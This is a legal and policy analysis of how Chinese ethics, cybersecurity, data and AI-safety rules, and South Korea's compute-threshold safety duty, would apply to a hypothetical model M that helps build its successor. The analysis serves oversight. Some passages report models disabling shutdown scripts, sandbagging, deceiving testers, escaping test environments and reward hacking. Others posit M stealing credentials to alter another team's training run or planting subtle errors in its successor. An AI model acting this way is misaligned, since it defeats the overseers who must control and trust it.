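China's general ethics rules are trial measures that the science ministry and nine other bodies put into force on 1 December 2023. They cover research on people and laboratory animals, and other research or development that may pose ethical risks to life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. They apply to companies as well as universities and hospitals, whether or not anyone plans to release the result.

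Under Article 9, an organisation must assess the ethical risks of its research activities, according to *CSET's (Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University. If an activity falls within the scope of the measures, the person in charge applies to the organisation's ethics committee, which normally decides within 30 days. Starting without the necessary approval or going beyond the approved scope is a violation. If a committee approved M as a coding assistant and M later ran whole experiments by itself, the developer might need to go back to the committee.

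The industry ministry published a draft of AI-specific measures in August 2025. The final version is dated 20 March 2026 and took effect on issue. The ministry announced it on 3 April. The measures contain duties and refer to penalties, so they are more than soft law, although Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls them a "guideline".

Article 2 of the Chinese text, reprinted by the Institute of Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, covers 人工智能科学研究、技术开发等活动, "AI scientific research, technology development and other activities". It applies to those that take place in mainland China and may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Training M is technology development, and so is using M to write code and produce data for its successor, but using M to answer payroll questions is not. Coverage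 depends on where the research takes place, not where the users are, so a Shanghai developer that sells only in Singapore would still come under these measures.

The developer could argue that automating experiments poses no ethical risk. The general measures do little to settle this, since they define an ethical risk as one "identified from an ethical perspective". But under Article 15 of the AI measures, reviewers must check whether users can control a model and whether there are plans for emergencies. Poor control is therefore one of the review's concerns, and the developer would find it hard to maintain that M doesn't raise it. The developer still makes the initial assessment itself, though. Even if it applies for approval, two committee members can handle the case under a simplified procedure when the risks are no greater than those of daily life.

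The general measures may also apply to AI research because they cover scientific activities that use "personal information or data", and a large collection of web text will contain some. But this wording appears in a paragraph about research with human participants, so the drafters may have had medical records and surveys in mind.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

The application must describe the algorithms, data sources and testing methods. If M generates training data for its successor and runs the tests, the successor's application should mention M. The generative AI filing is less direct, since M would come up there only if the developer launched the successor.

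*CSET's (Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) translates the draft, which required the risk assessment to consider the "intended use, misuse, and abuse" of the technology. The final text mentions only the risks of the technology's expected application. M is expected to be used for research on its successor, so the assessment should cover that use. But the final text no longer expressly requires the developer to consider what a thief could do with M's parameters, or what an employee could do with a version that never refuses a request.

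The rule on committees also changed. The draft required one only from organisations with "the necessary prerequisites", which a small laboratory could have used as an excuse not to set one up. The final Article 9 refers instead to the 2023 measures, which require an organisation working on AI to have a committee if its research involves sensitive ethical areas. This is narrower than the introduction to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which says that all companies engaged in AI development must set up a committee. An organisation without a suitable committee must use an outside service centre for any project within the scope of the rules.

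### Does M need a second review?

For some projects, approval by the organisation's own committee is not enough, and a panel of outside experts must review its opinion. The 2023 list has seven items, including certain research on human embryos and clinical studies of invasive brain-computer interfaces. The 2026 measures have their own list, with the three items that also covered AI in 2023:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
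- models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or personal health.

The item on autonomous systems seems closest to automated AI research. M may well be highly autonomous if it chooses experiments, runs them and acts on the results, but the system must also be for use in a risky setting. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so an official could argue that a computing cluster that holds valuable model parameters is such a setting. However, the reference to personal health suggests that the drafters were thinking of something more like vehicles, medical equipment or industrial machinery. The item would fit much better if the developer let M run a robotic laboratory that handled toxic chemicals.

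The item on public opinion could cover M because it applies to the *development* of a model with the listed capability, whereas Article 17 of the Interim Measures applies to a service. A general language model that can write persuasive text at scale arguably has that capability before anyone outside the company uses it. The developer could answer that M cannot mobilise anyone while only its researchers have access. That answer is weaker for a successor intended for the firm's public chatbot, since the list would make little sense if development counted only once the model had users. The laboratory has no such plans, so it has a better case that the item does not cover its work.

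Under Article 26, a developer can skip the expert review if the activity is already subject to registration, filing or approval under rules such as those on generative AI services, and if that process includes compliance with ethical requirements. In *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), the industry ministry's science and technology department describes this exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies. M has no filing, so the exemption could not apply to it. If M were on the list, it could face an outside review that a public model avoids. It is unclear whether the firm could rely on a filing that it plans to make after the successor's training finishes.

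A provincial authority or a central ministry sets up the expert panel. It has at least five specialists in the field, as well as experts in areas such as ethics and law. Members of the committee that gave the first opinion cannot take part. The panel assesses whether that opinion was lawful and reasonable, and Article 29 of the 2023 measures requires it to consider the needs of technology development and China's circumstances. Two thirds of all the panel's experts must agree for approval.

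### Is ethics review a safety check on automated AI research?

If M is not on the list, its review stays largely within the company. The company's ethics committee must have at least seven members, including technical experts, specialists in fields such as ethics and law, and people from other organisations. For AI, the 2026 measures call for experts in the technology, its applications, ethics and law. The company provides staff and money, and must ensure that the committee can work independently. It also registers the committee's members and rules on a national platform and files a yearly report on the committee's work, but it must register individual projects only if they are on the list.

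Article 15 covers whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in" a model's basic operations, in Geopolitechs' translation. M's users are the researchers, so a committee that took the criteria seriously could ask how they would stop a training run that M had launched. It could also examine the plan for continuous monitoring and check that logs record enough about the data, models and systems at each stage. With good logs, the developer could trace a fault in the successor back to code or data that M had produced. The committee can refuse approval, or suspend or end a project later.

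But the measures do not require tests of whether M evades restrictions, hides mistakes or sabotages code, and they set no level of capability or autonomy at which the developer must stop. Follow-up reviews normally take place at least every 12 months, or every six months for projects on the list, but M is used in-house for only six months. The person in charge must report changes in risk between reviews, but can do so only if the researchers notice them.

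Officials have mostly described other dangers, and the ministry's explanation gives algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes as examples of ethical risks. The government began a pilot programme for AI ethics review in May 2026, and Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) mentions discrimination and emotional dependence. The pilot's tasks include expert review of high-risk activities and a system for reporting ethical risks, according to GMT8 Press, so practice may still develop. For now, ethics review works mainly to protect research participants, users and public order. A committee could use it as a safety check on automated AI research, but nothing obliges the committee to examine the specific risks of a model that helps build its successor.

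The penalties are also unclear. The AI measures contain no scale of fines. The draft named only the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress as a basis for punishment, and the final Article 32 adds the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. These laws have their own conditions, so officials might find it difficult to use the three added laws against the laboratory if it skipped the review of M but kept its network secure and its data lawful.

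### An incident on the research network

Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, covers AI, but it addresses the state rather than developers, so M's developer does not have to do anything under it. Under the article, the state supports basic AI research, algorithms, training data resources and computing power, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring and security supervision. According to the legislative report in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, some lawmakers, local authorities and members of the public had asked for a response to the rapid development of AI. Article 20 gives officials a legal basis for future rules, but none of the fines in the amending decision punishes a breach of it.

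The law's ordinary security duties matter more. They apply to companies that run networks in mainland China, and a developer's research cluster should count even if no customer can connect to it. In *CSET's Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), Article 23 requires network operators to appoint people responsible for security, prevent intrusions and keep relevant network logs for at least six months. Under Article 27, they must have an emergency plan, and they must carry out the plan and report to the authorities if an incident endangers cybersecurity.

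These duties could apply to automated AI research in an incident like OpenAI's in July 2026, when agents compromised its research infrastructure. Suppose M obtained a password it was not allowed to have and used it to change another team's training run. The law requires protection against "unauthorized access" without limiting this to human intruders or outsiders. The better reading is that a serious case would be a cybersecurity incident, because the danger to the network and its data would be the same as from an outside intruder. The developer could object that M was its own software and never left its network. The duty would probably not apply if M had permission to edit its successor's training code and only put a subtle error into it.

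A network operator that neglects these duties faces a warning and possibly a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan if the operator refuses to correct the problem or endangers cybersecurity. If the consequences are grave, such as a large data leak, the maximum for ordinary operators is now 2 million yuan, up from 100,000, according to Library of Congress' *China* (2026). Operators of critical infrastructure face fines of up to 10 million. The 2 million yuan maximum, about $286,000, is small compared with the cost of training a model of M's size.

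### Training data before launch

The Data Security Law took effect on 1 September 2021 and the Personal Information Protection Law on 1 November 2021, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. Both apply to the handling of data, which includes collecting, storing and using it, so the developer has duties from when it starts gathering M's training data, not only from launch. The amended Cybersecurity Law expressly requires network operators to follow the Personal Information Protection Law when they handle personal information.

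If M's training text contains people's names and medical histories, the developer needs those people's consent or another legal ground to use it. This duty applies even while M stays in-house, unlike the similar one in the Interim Measures. Serious violations can bring fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, far more than under the Cybersecurity Law. The Data Security Law requires secure handling of data in general, not just personal data, and has stricter rules for data that the state classifies as important.

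*CSET's Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence* says that, for services offered to the public, the national standard adds procedures to keep personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has permission. The paper expresses doubt that the stricter measures can be enforced in such a competitive industry.

These laws protect the people and interests connected with the data and do not regulate how M uses it in research. If M replaced part of the successor's training text with invented examples that contained no personal details, the Personal Information Protection Law would no longer apply to that part, but more of the successor's training would depend on M.

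### Technical supporters under the deep synthesis rules

The deep synthesis rules have applied since January 2023 to technology that generates text, voices, music, images or virtual people. They place duties on companies that use it to provide internet information services and on "technical supporters", which supply the technology behind those services. According to Han Kun's 2026 overview, both service providers and technical supporters must file their algorithms if the public-opinion condition is met.

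A developer is a "technical supporter" only if it supports an internet information service. While M only helps its own developer's researchers, there is no such service, so the laboratory is not a technical supporter. The term becomes relevant once M is used in someone else's service. For example, the developer behind the retailer's shopping assistant could be a technical supporter even if it successfully argued that only the retailer was a provider under the Interim Measures.

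The firm's chatbot is a harder case. If M rewrites the chatbot's answers, the firm is using M in an internet information service, and these rules probably apply. If M only generates training data for the chatbot's next version, its link to the service seems too remote for the rules to apply, because they concern technology used to provide the service, and the chatbot's own model produces everything users see.

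### New rules in 2026 and the missing AI law

China's other new AI rules of 2026 mostly concern products and local industry. The July issue of *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest by the law firm Merits & Tree, lists nine Chinese legal and policy developments, none of which is a safety rule for frontier models. The CAC reported that a campaign against misuse of AI applications had dealt with more than 14,000 products. Wuhan published draft measures to support the development of AI agents.

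A national AI law could apply more widely, but China does not have one yet. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) reports that the State Council, China's cabinet, announced in 2023 that it would work towards such a law. The State Council planned to send a draft to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, in 2024. By October 2025 the project had stalled, and Caixin Global (2025) described the new article in the Cybersecurity Law as part of a move towards a more flexible framework.

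The government took up the idea again in 2026. In March, the legislature promised only more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). The State Council's plan in May went further, calling for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation and for better rules on data, computing power and algorithms, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). A rule on computing power could apply to M before release if it required developers to report large training runs, but the plan could equally lead to rules on building and sharing data centres.

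On 4 November 2026, the day after a press conference by China's planning agency, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China still had no dedicated national AI law but would speed up basic, comprehensive AI legislation. Two days later, the Standing Committee finished a legislative session. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) lists no AI law among those adopted, although the lawmakers did ratify an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization.

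Scholars have published their own proposals, which have no legal force. Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) describes the Artificial Intelligence Model Law 2.0, which Chinese universities and legal institutes released in April 2024. It would require a licence for AI on a "negative list" and only registration for other AI activities, to avoid overburdening the industry. Whether such a system would cover M depends on whether "activities" includes development. If it does, the laboratory would have to register or obtain a licence even though it offers M to no one. If the final law instead required registration only for products and services, M would remain outside it, as it does under the Interim Measures.

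## What does China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 say about loss of control and self-improvement?

The AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document, contains China's most direct official discussion of loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards body under the CAC, has published three versions: 1.0 in September 2024, 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Version 2.0 made preventing loss of control a governing principle. Version 3.0, the current version, adds a warning about AI that improves itself.

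The framework is not limited to systems offered to the public. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) covers risks at every stage of an AI system, from design, training and testing to deployment and maintenance, and does not exempt in-house research. The later versions also contain guidelines for research and development. M therefore comes under the framework from the start of training, whether the firm or the laboratory owns it.

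### Three types of risk and five grades

Version 2.0 divides risks into three types. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, for example from biased training data or flaws in a model. Application risks arise when people use or misuse AI, for example to carry out a cyberattack. Derivative risks are wider effects on society and the environment, such as job losses and heavy demand for electricity and water. Version 1.0 had only the first two types, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

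TC260 pairs specific risks with technical countermeasures. It also proposes governance measures for the state and industry, such as ethics reviews, safety assessments and shared databases of risks. The last part has guidelines for each stage of a system's life: research and development, deployment, operation and use. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts more than 30 of these guidelines and describes version 1.0 as more of a declaration and 2.0 as more like an instruction manual.

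Version 2.0 also introduced five risk grades, from low to extremely serious. The grade depends on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and the scale of that use. M would rate highly for intelligence, but only the developer's own researchers use it. An assessor might therefore give it a lower grade than a weaker chatbot with millions of users, even though M can edit the training code of the next model. The grade would depend largely on how the assessor weighed the three factors, and on whether "scale" meant the number of users or the amount of work M does.

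### From a distant risk to a governing principle

Version 1.0 listed uncontrollable AI last under "ethical risks", after discrimination and disruption of the social order. TC260 wrote that AI might in future acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from people. It proposed no measure specifically against this danger. Of its two measures against ethical risks, one dealt with discrimination and the other called for emergency controls on AI in key sectors such as government and critical infrastructure. Emergency controls could help against an uncontrollable system, but a model in a company's laboratory would not normally be in one of those sectors.

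The warning in version 2.0 is similar but adds the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, a report for the state-run newspaper China Daily, quotes TC260 as writing that such "leaps" "cannot be excluded" in the future. AI might then acquire resources, copy itself, develop self-awareness and seek power, and so compete with people for control. Self-improvement could cause such a leap, but the warning does not mention a cause, and building a better model is not among the four behaviours it lists.

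The rest of the document changed more. Version 1.0 had four principles, none about control, and Version 2.0 added a fifth on trustworthy applications and "the prevention of the loss of control". Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology whom Jiang cites, says the principle is meant to guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival.

Framework 2.0 has a new appendix on trustworthy AI that puts human control first. The appendix calls for a "human control system" at "critical stages", so that people keep the final decision, according to Sheehan and Singer's (2025) Carnegie Endowment commentary, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. They also report that 2.0 adds circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, a countermeasure that 1.0 lacked.

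For M, a circuit breaker could be a command that stops all its jobs and cancels its passwords. This would help if M started to interfere with other teams' training runs, but it would not remove an error that M had already put into its successor's training data. The principle of human control could help with such errors if the "critical stages" include choosing training data. For example, a researcher might have to approve each dataset, although this would be a weak check if the researcher had read only M's own summary of the data.

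### Self-improvement enters the text in 2026

The preface of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes an already visible, self-accelerating trend in which models learn and optimise by themselves and improve recursively. It says the speed and direction of progress might exceed what people can predict and control, and calls for attention and vigilance.

Recursive self-improvement is a cycle in which each AI system helps to build a better one. M's six months of research would be one round of such a cycle, with people still taking part. The preface contains no threshold for when the cycle becomes too fast, and no request that developers report how much of their research AI does. The preface matters because it shows that TC260 now treats self-improvement as a present trend, while a year earlier it was still writing about possible future leaps.

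The concern had reached senior policy circles before then. *Special Edition*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that Zheng Nanning warned at the 2025 World AI Conference that humans could lose control of AI through recursive self-improvement. Zheng had briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, on AI that April.

Version 3.0 also describes misbehaviour as a present risk of models themselves. A model may break rules to complete a task, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its testers or hide what it can do. TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script or deliberately performed worse once they recognised a test. Other models broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems to raise their scores. None of this requires a public service, so M could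 do the same while it runs experiments for its successor.

Version 3.0 still lists AI escaping human control altogether among the derivative risks. Its fifth principle, however, now lists runaway agents as a prominent risk. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control.

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
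|---|---|---|---|
| Types of risk | Inherent, application | Inherent, application, derivative | Inherent, application, derivative |
| Principle on loss of control | None | Added as a fifth principle | Kept, with runaway agents as an example |
| Main warning | AI may try to seize control in future | Sudden leaps in intelligence cannot be ruled out | Recursive self-improvement is already visible |
| Guidelines arranged by | Type of developer or user | Stage of the system's life | Stage of the system's life |

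### Guidance for a model that helps build its successor

Version 1.0 already listed tasks for developers, most of which apply before release. TC260 asked developers to follow research ethics, secure their training environment, use reliable alignment methods (ways of making a model behave as intended) and test models regularly, including in sandboxes (closed test environments). It also asked them to keep nuclear, biological and chemical weapons data out of the training set. TC260 told users in key sectors to keep AI "subject to human control", but the list for developers had no equivalent instruction.

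Framework 2.0 arranges its guidelines by stage, which makes M harder to place because M is still under development but its researchers already use it every day. Geopolitechs gives the ability to return to an earlier version as an example of a development-stage measure, and logging as an example of an operation-stage measure. A developer that applied only the development guidelines to M might not keep logs of what M did. Returning to an earlier version would not help if M had also written the training code for that version.

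Both sets of guidelines probably apply, because they cover activities, and a developer can work on a model in one activity and use the same model as a tool in another. The framework carries no penalties, so an authority is unlikely to have to decide whether both apply.

TC260 also warned in 2024 that security flaws in a foundation model (a general model on which developers build others) can spread to models adapted from it. The countermeasure in 2.0 is to strengthen the assessment of such flaws, an answer Sheehan and Singer consider unsatisfying. These provisions would fit a successor fine-tuned from M, but they fit less well if the developer trains the successor from scratch and M supplies only data and code.

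An item in version 3.0 on synthetic data, which is training material generated by an AI system, is closer to that case. TC260 says a model can lose rare information and build up errors and biases if quality control is poor, or if such data is repeatedly mixed into training sets without being identified and screened. A developer that took this risk seriously would label everything M had generated for the successor and check it before use.

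These checks would find bad examples more easily than hidden traits like the one in Dubiński and colleagues' number sequences. For M's code, the closest item in 3.0 concerns defects and backdoors in development frameworks and other components, which could include training software that M had written. M's choice of experiments fits neither item, though it may influence the successor just as much.

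Version 2.0 also warns, in a passage Sheehan and Singer quote, that relying on AI tools may weaken people's capacity for independent learning and research. If researchers using M stopped writing training code themselves, they might slowly lose the ability to find M's mistakes.

### How a framework turns into a standard

TC260's framework does not bind anyone by itself. The CAC's announcement describes version 2.0 as a "technical document" of the standards committee. The CAC guided the work, and China's national computer emergency response centre organised the drafting with research institutes and companies. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors. The drafting group for version 3.0 included the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a CAC technical centre, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

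In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a reprinted television interview, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says regulators can judge companies against version 3.0 of the framework, although it is not mandatory. Wen also expects companies that follow it to earn more trust from consumers. Both incentives are stronger for a company that sells to consumers than for a laboratory that uses its models only for in-house research.

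Technical standards usually come next. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Ten days after 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States does with comparable guidance from its own standards institute.

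Loss of control has moved more slowly along this path. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reported that frontier risks, meaning severe risks from the most capable models, appeared in plans for technical standards in early 2025. That September, TC260 issued practice guidelines on classifying and responding to AI security incidents, but these do not explicitly address frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international survey of research needs, cites a TC260 research report, a step before a standard, on standardising the safety of agents. Version 3.0 has an appendix on managing the risks of agents, but like the rest of the framework, it is soft law. As of late 2026, TC260 does not appear to have issued a national standard specifically on loss of control.

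Loss of control has no established definition for AI in the Chinese literature, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University. The paper distinguishes two sides of the term: a system no longer works according to set rules or people's wishes, or people lose the ability to operate and manage it. If M cheated on an experiment and a researcher stopped it within a minute, only the first would apply. A standard that included such cases would require many more reports than one limited to systems that nobody could stop.

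Version 1.0 contained the most promising idea for covering M. TC260 proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities had reached "a certain threshold", for which it gave no figure, and requiring them to have safety protection throughout their life cycle, including research and development. Such a rule would depend on the system's capacities, so it could cover M at both the firm and the laboratory. The registers that the CAC runs are for services to the public.

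### Does loss of control rank above content control?

In a commentary that Jiang summarises, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, calls version 2.0 a "major leap" in governance logic because its central aim has moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control. Wang adds that it brings humanity's long-term survival into AI safety governance. The CAC published the commentary on its own website, so it is closer to an official explanation than to an outside assessment.

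Sheehan and Singer are more cautious. They see the attention to loss of control as a real attempt to prepare for large-scale risks, and they think the framework is meant mainly for domestic regulators and companies, not for foreign audiences. But the framework covers nearly thirty risks. Control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they do not expect that to change. They also think China still gives more weight to the opportunities of AI development than to its risks.

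The binding rules support the sceptical view. They require a developer that launches a chatbot to test it with thousands of questions, mostly about content, but they require no comparable test of whether an internal research model evades its restrictions. Versions 1.0 and 3.0 of the framework make the innovative development of AI a first priority. Chinese experts also disagree about how urgent the risk of losing control is. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledges the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), but ranks it as a medium-to-low governance priority because it is unlikely in the near term.

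Later events suggest that the issue is getting more official attention. In September 2026, shortly before version 3.0 of the framework appeared, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control risks. Presidents Trump and Xi held a summit that month and discussed AI again in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reported that, by China's account of the November talks, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Wang's description of a change in official thinking is therefore plausible, but the change has not yet produced duties for a developer that keeps its model in-house.

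### What Chinese developers have promised

Seventeen developers, including DeepSeek, ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu, also signed a joint set of AI safety commitments in December 2024, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). A state-backed industry alliance organised the signing, and the commitments were revised at the World AI Conference in July 2025. They are voluntary, so a company that broke one would not be fined, but it would risk its reputation and its standing with officials.

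In the same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published more detailed guidance for companies, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. These thresholds concern what a model can do, so a developer can test for them before anyone outside has access. If M's developer adopted the framework, it could test M before letting it launch training runs, and again after the researchers gave it more freedom. If the developer tested M only before a public launch, M could already have started training its successor.

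Few companies had published a comparable policy by the end of 2025. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai. Two of these companies are also linked to the 2024 commitments, so signing did not necessarily lead to a published plan. Companies may do more safety work than they publish. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* notes that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks, but did not release the results.

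Chinese developers' safety work may have improved since then. Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had a new safety department and that DeepSeek was working against reward hacking by agents, which means scoring well in training without doing the task as intended. That work matters for automated AI research because an agent that games its experiments can mislead the people who rely on the results. In May 2026, however, Concordia AI found in its own monitoring that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. An outside monitor can test only the models it has access to, which would not include M.

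## Which models fall under South Korea's safety duty, and what does it require?

South Korea's AI Basic Act goes further than the register TC260 proposed in 2024, because it imposes a binding safety duty with a threshold of 10^26 operations. M is above the threshold, at 1.2 × 10^26. For the duty to apply, M must also meet two other conditions that leave more room for judgement, and its developer must be an AI business operator, which is doubtful if the developer never provides M to anyone.

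### Three conditions, all of them necessary

The duty is in Article 32 of the Act, which itself mentions only compute. In the translation given by Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, it covers AI systems whose "cumulative amount of computation for learning" reaches a standard in a presidential decree. Article 24 of that decree, which took effect with the Act, has three parts:

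- training the system took at least 10^26 operations in total;
- the system uses state-of-the-art AI technology;
- its level of risk could have broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

A system must meet all three conditions to fall under the duty. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* reports that the government amended the decree in July 2026, but ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026) listed the same three conditions in November. These systems are usually called "high-performance AI", although some lawyers write "frontier AI" or "large-scale AI". "High-impact AI" is a separate category with its own duties, for systems used in areas such as hiring, lending and medical devices.

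The conditions on technology and risk narrow the Act. In Park's translation, Article 32 leaves only the standard for computation to the decree, so a lawyer could argue that the government had no power to exempt large models it considers harmless. Developers benefit from the exemption and have no reason to challenge it.

M is clearly an "AI system", which CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines as a system that infers results, such as predictions or decisions, that affect real and virtual environments. M fits this definition because it decides which experiments to run and launches them on a cluster. Park adds that the decree's test is not limited to general-purpose models, so a very large model that could only write training code might qualify too.

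The technology condition concerns the methods a system uses, not its rank on a benchmark. A model that helps to build its own successor will usually contain its developer's newest methods, so M would probably meet the condition. A developer could more easily dispute that a model with an old design and a very large training run meets it. The condition also shifts over time, so M might meet it during its six months of research and fail it three years later, even if M is unchanged.

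The developer's best argument is on the risk condition, where it can argue that a model used by only a few dozen researchers, as M might be, has no broad effect on anyone's life or rights. But Park and DLA Piper both describe a level of risk that could have such effects, so the harm need not have happened. A version of M that never refuses a request and can plan a serious cyberattack has that potential even in the laboratory. The developer could still point to strict access controls, since ZDNet Korea writes that the government considers the expected extent of the damage. It is less clear whether an assessor could count faults that M might pass to its successor, because any harm would then come from a different system.

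### A total, not a speed

Some summaries give the wrong unit for the threshold. Andrew Eichen's otherwise detailed guide for the privacy association IAPP puts it at 10^26 floating-point operations "per second". *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), from the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, and Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) correctly give it as a total number of operations. The abbreviations are easy to confuse because "FLOPs" often means a number of operations and "FLOPS" a number per second.

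A cluster that performs 1.2 × 10^19 useful operations per second would finish M's training in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. If the threshold were a speed, that cluster would have to be more than eight million times faster for the rule to apply, so the rule would cover nobody.

### Working out the total

Written out, the rule of thumb behind M's total is

training compute = 6 × parameters active per token × training tokens.

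The factor of six comes from the two parts of a training step. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

The formula counts only *active* parameters because many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through a small part of the network. M could also reach its total with 400 billion active parameters and 50 trillion tokens:

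6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26.

Now take a model with 32 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 2.9 × 10^24.

That is roughly a thirty-fifth of the Korean threshold and also below the EU's lower figure of 10^25. The developer would have to train the same model on about 520 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. The parameter count a company announces can therefore be misleading. A mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters may activate only 32 billion of them for each token, which would leave it far below the threshold.

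The formula leaves out some operations, which matters only for a model close to the threshold. A developer whose estimate came to 0.97 × 10^26 operations would need to count them from its own computing records.

### Has any real model crossed the line?

Park found in 2026 that no Korean model had reached 10^26 operations and that only a few American models appeared to have done so. Park cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI of 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but warns that such figures are speculative. Both models date from 2025. Newer flagship models may well exceed the threshold too, but developers seldom publish the figures needed to check this.

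| Model | Training compute | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 5 × 10^26 | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 3.8 × 10^26 | 3.8 |
| M | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 |
| Example with 32 billion active parameters | 2.9 × 10^24 | 0.03 |

At a briefing in September 2025, however, MSIT said that no model in South Korea or abroad met the standard, but that it expected some to do so soon, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 had already been released by then. The ministry may have been unwilling to rely on outside estimates, or may have thought the models failed another condition. When the Act took effect, Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported only that the rules would cover a very limited set of advanced models. MSIT does not appear to have publicly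 named a model that qualifies.

For now, the duty mostly concerns foreign companies and future Korean models. If M's developer were in Seoul, M would be the first Korean model known to be above the threshold.

### What counts as "computation for learning"?

M's pre-training on text clearly counts, but it is harder to say what else does. The question matters more for automated AI research because so much of its computation happens outside the main training run. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines*, MSIT's safety guideline covers how to determine whether the duty applies. It may also contain more detailed counting rules, but the answers below are based on the wording of the Act.

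Reinforcement learning should count, because it changes the model's parameters and the Act refers to a cumulative amount. But much of the computation goes into running the model's attempts at tasks, and only some into adjusting its parameters afterwards. Suppose a developer spends 0.9 × 10^26 operations on pre-training and 0.2 × 10^26 on reinforcement learning, with three quarters of the latter going to attempts. Counting everything gives 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold, while excluding the attempts gives 0.95 × 10^26, which is below it. Counting the attempts is the more natural reading, since the developer runs them only to train the model.

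Synthetic data is less certain. When the successor trains on text that M wrote, that training counts like any other. The doubt concerns the computation M used to write the text. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so ten trillion tokens from M would take

2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24,

or 8% of the threshold. A ministry could call this computation for the successor's learning, because it had no other purpose. The developer could answer that it was preparing data, much as a company does when it filters web pages, and that the operations took place in M and not in the successor. The developer's reading is closer to the text, which attaches the total to a particular system.

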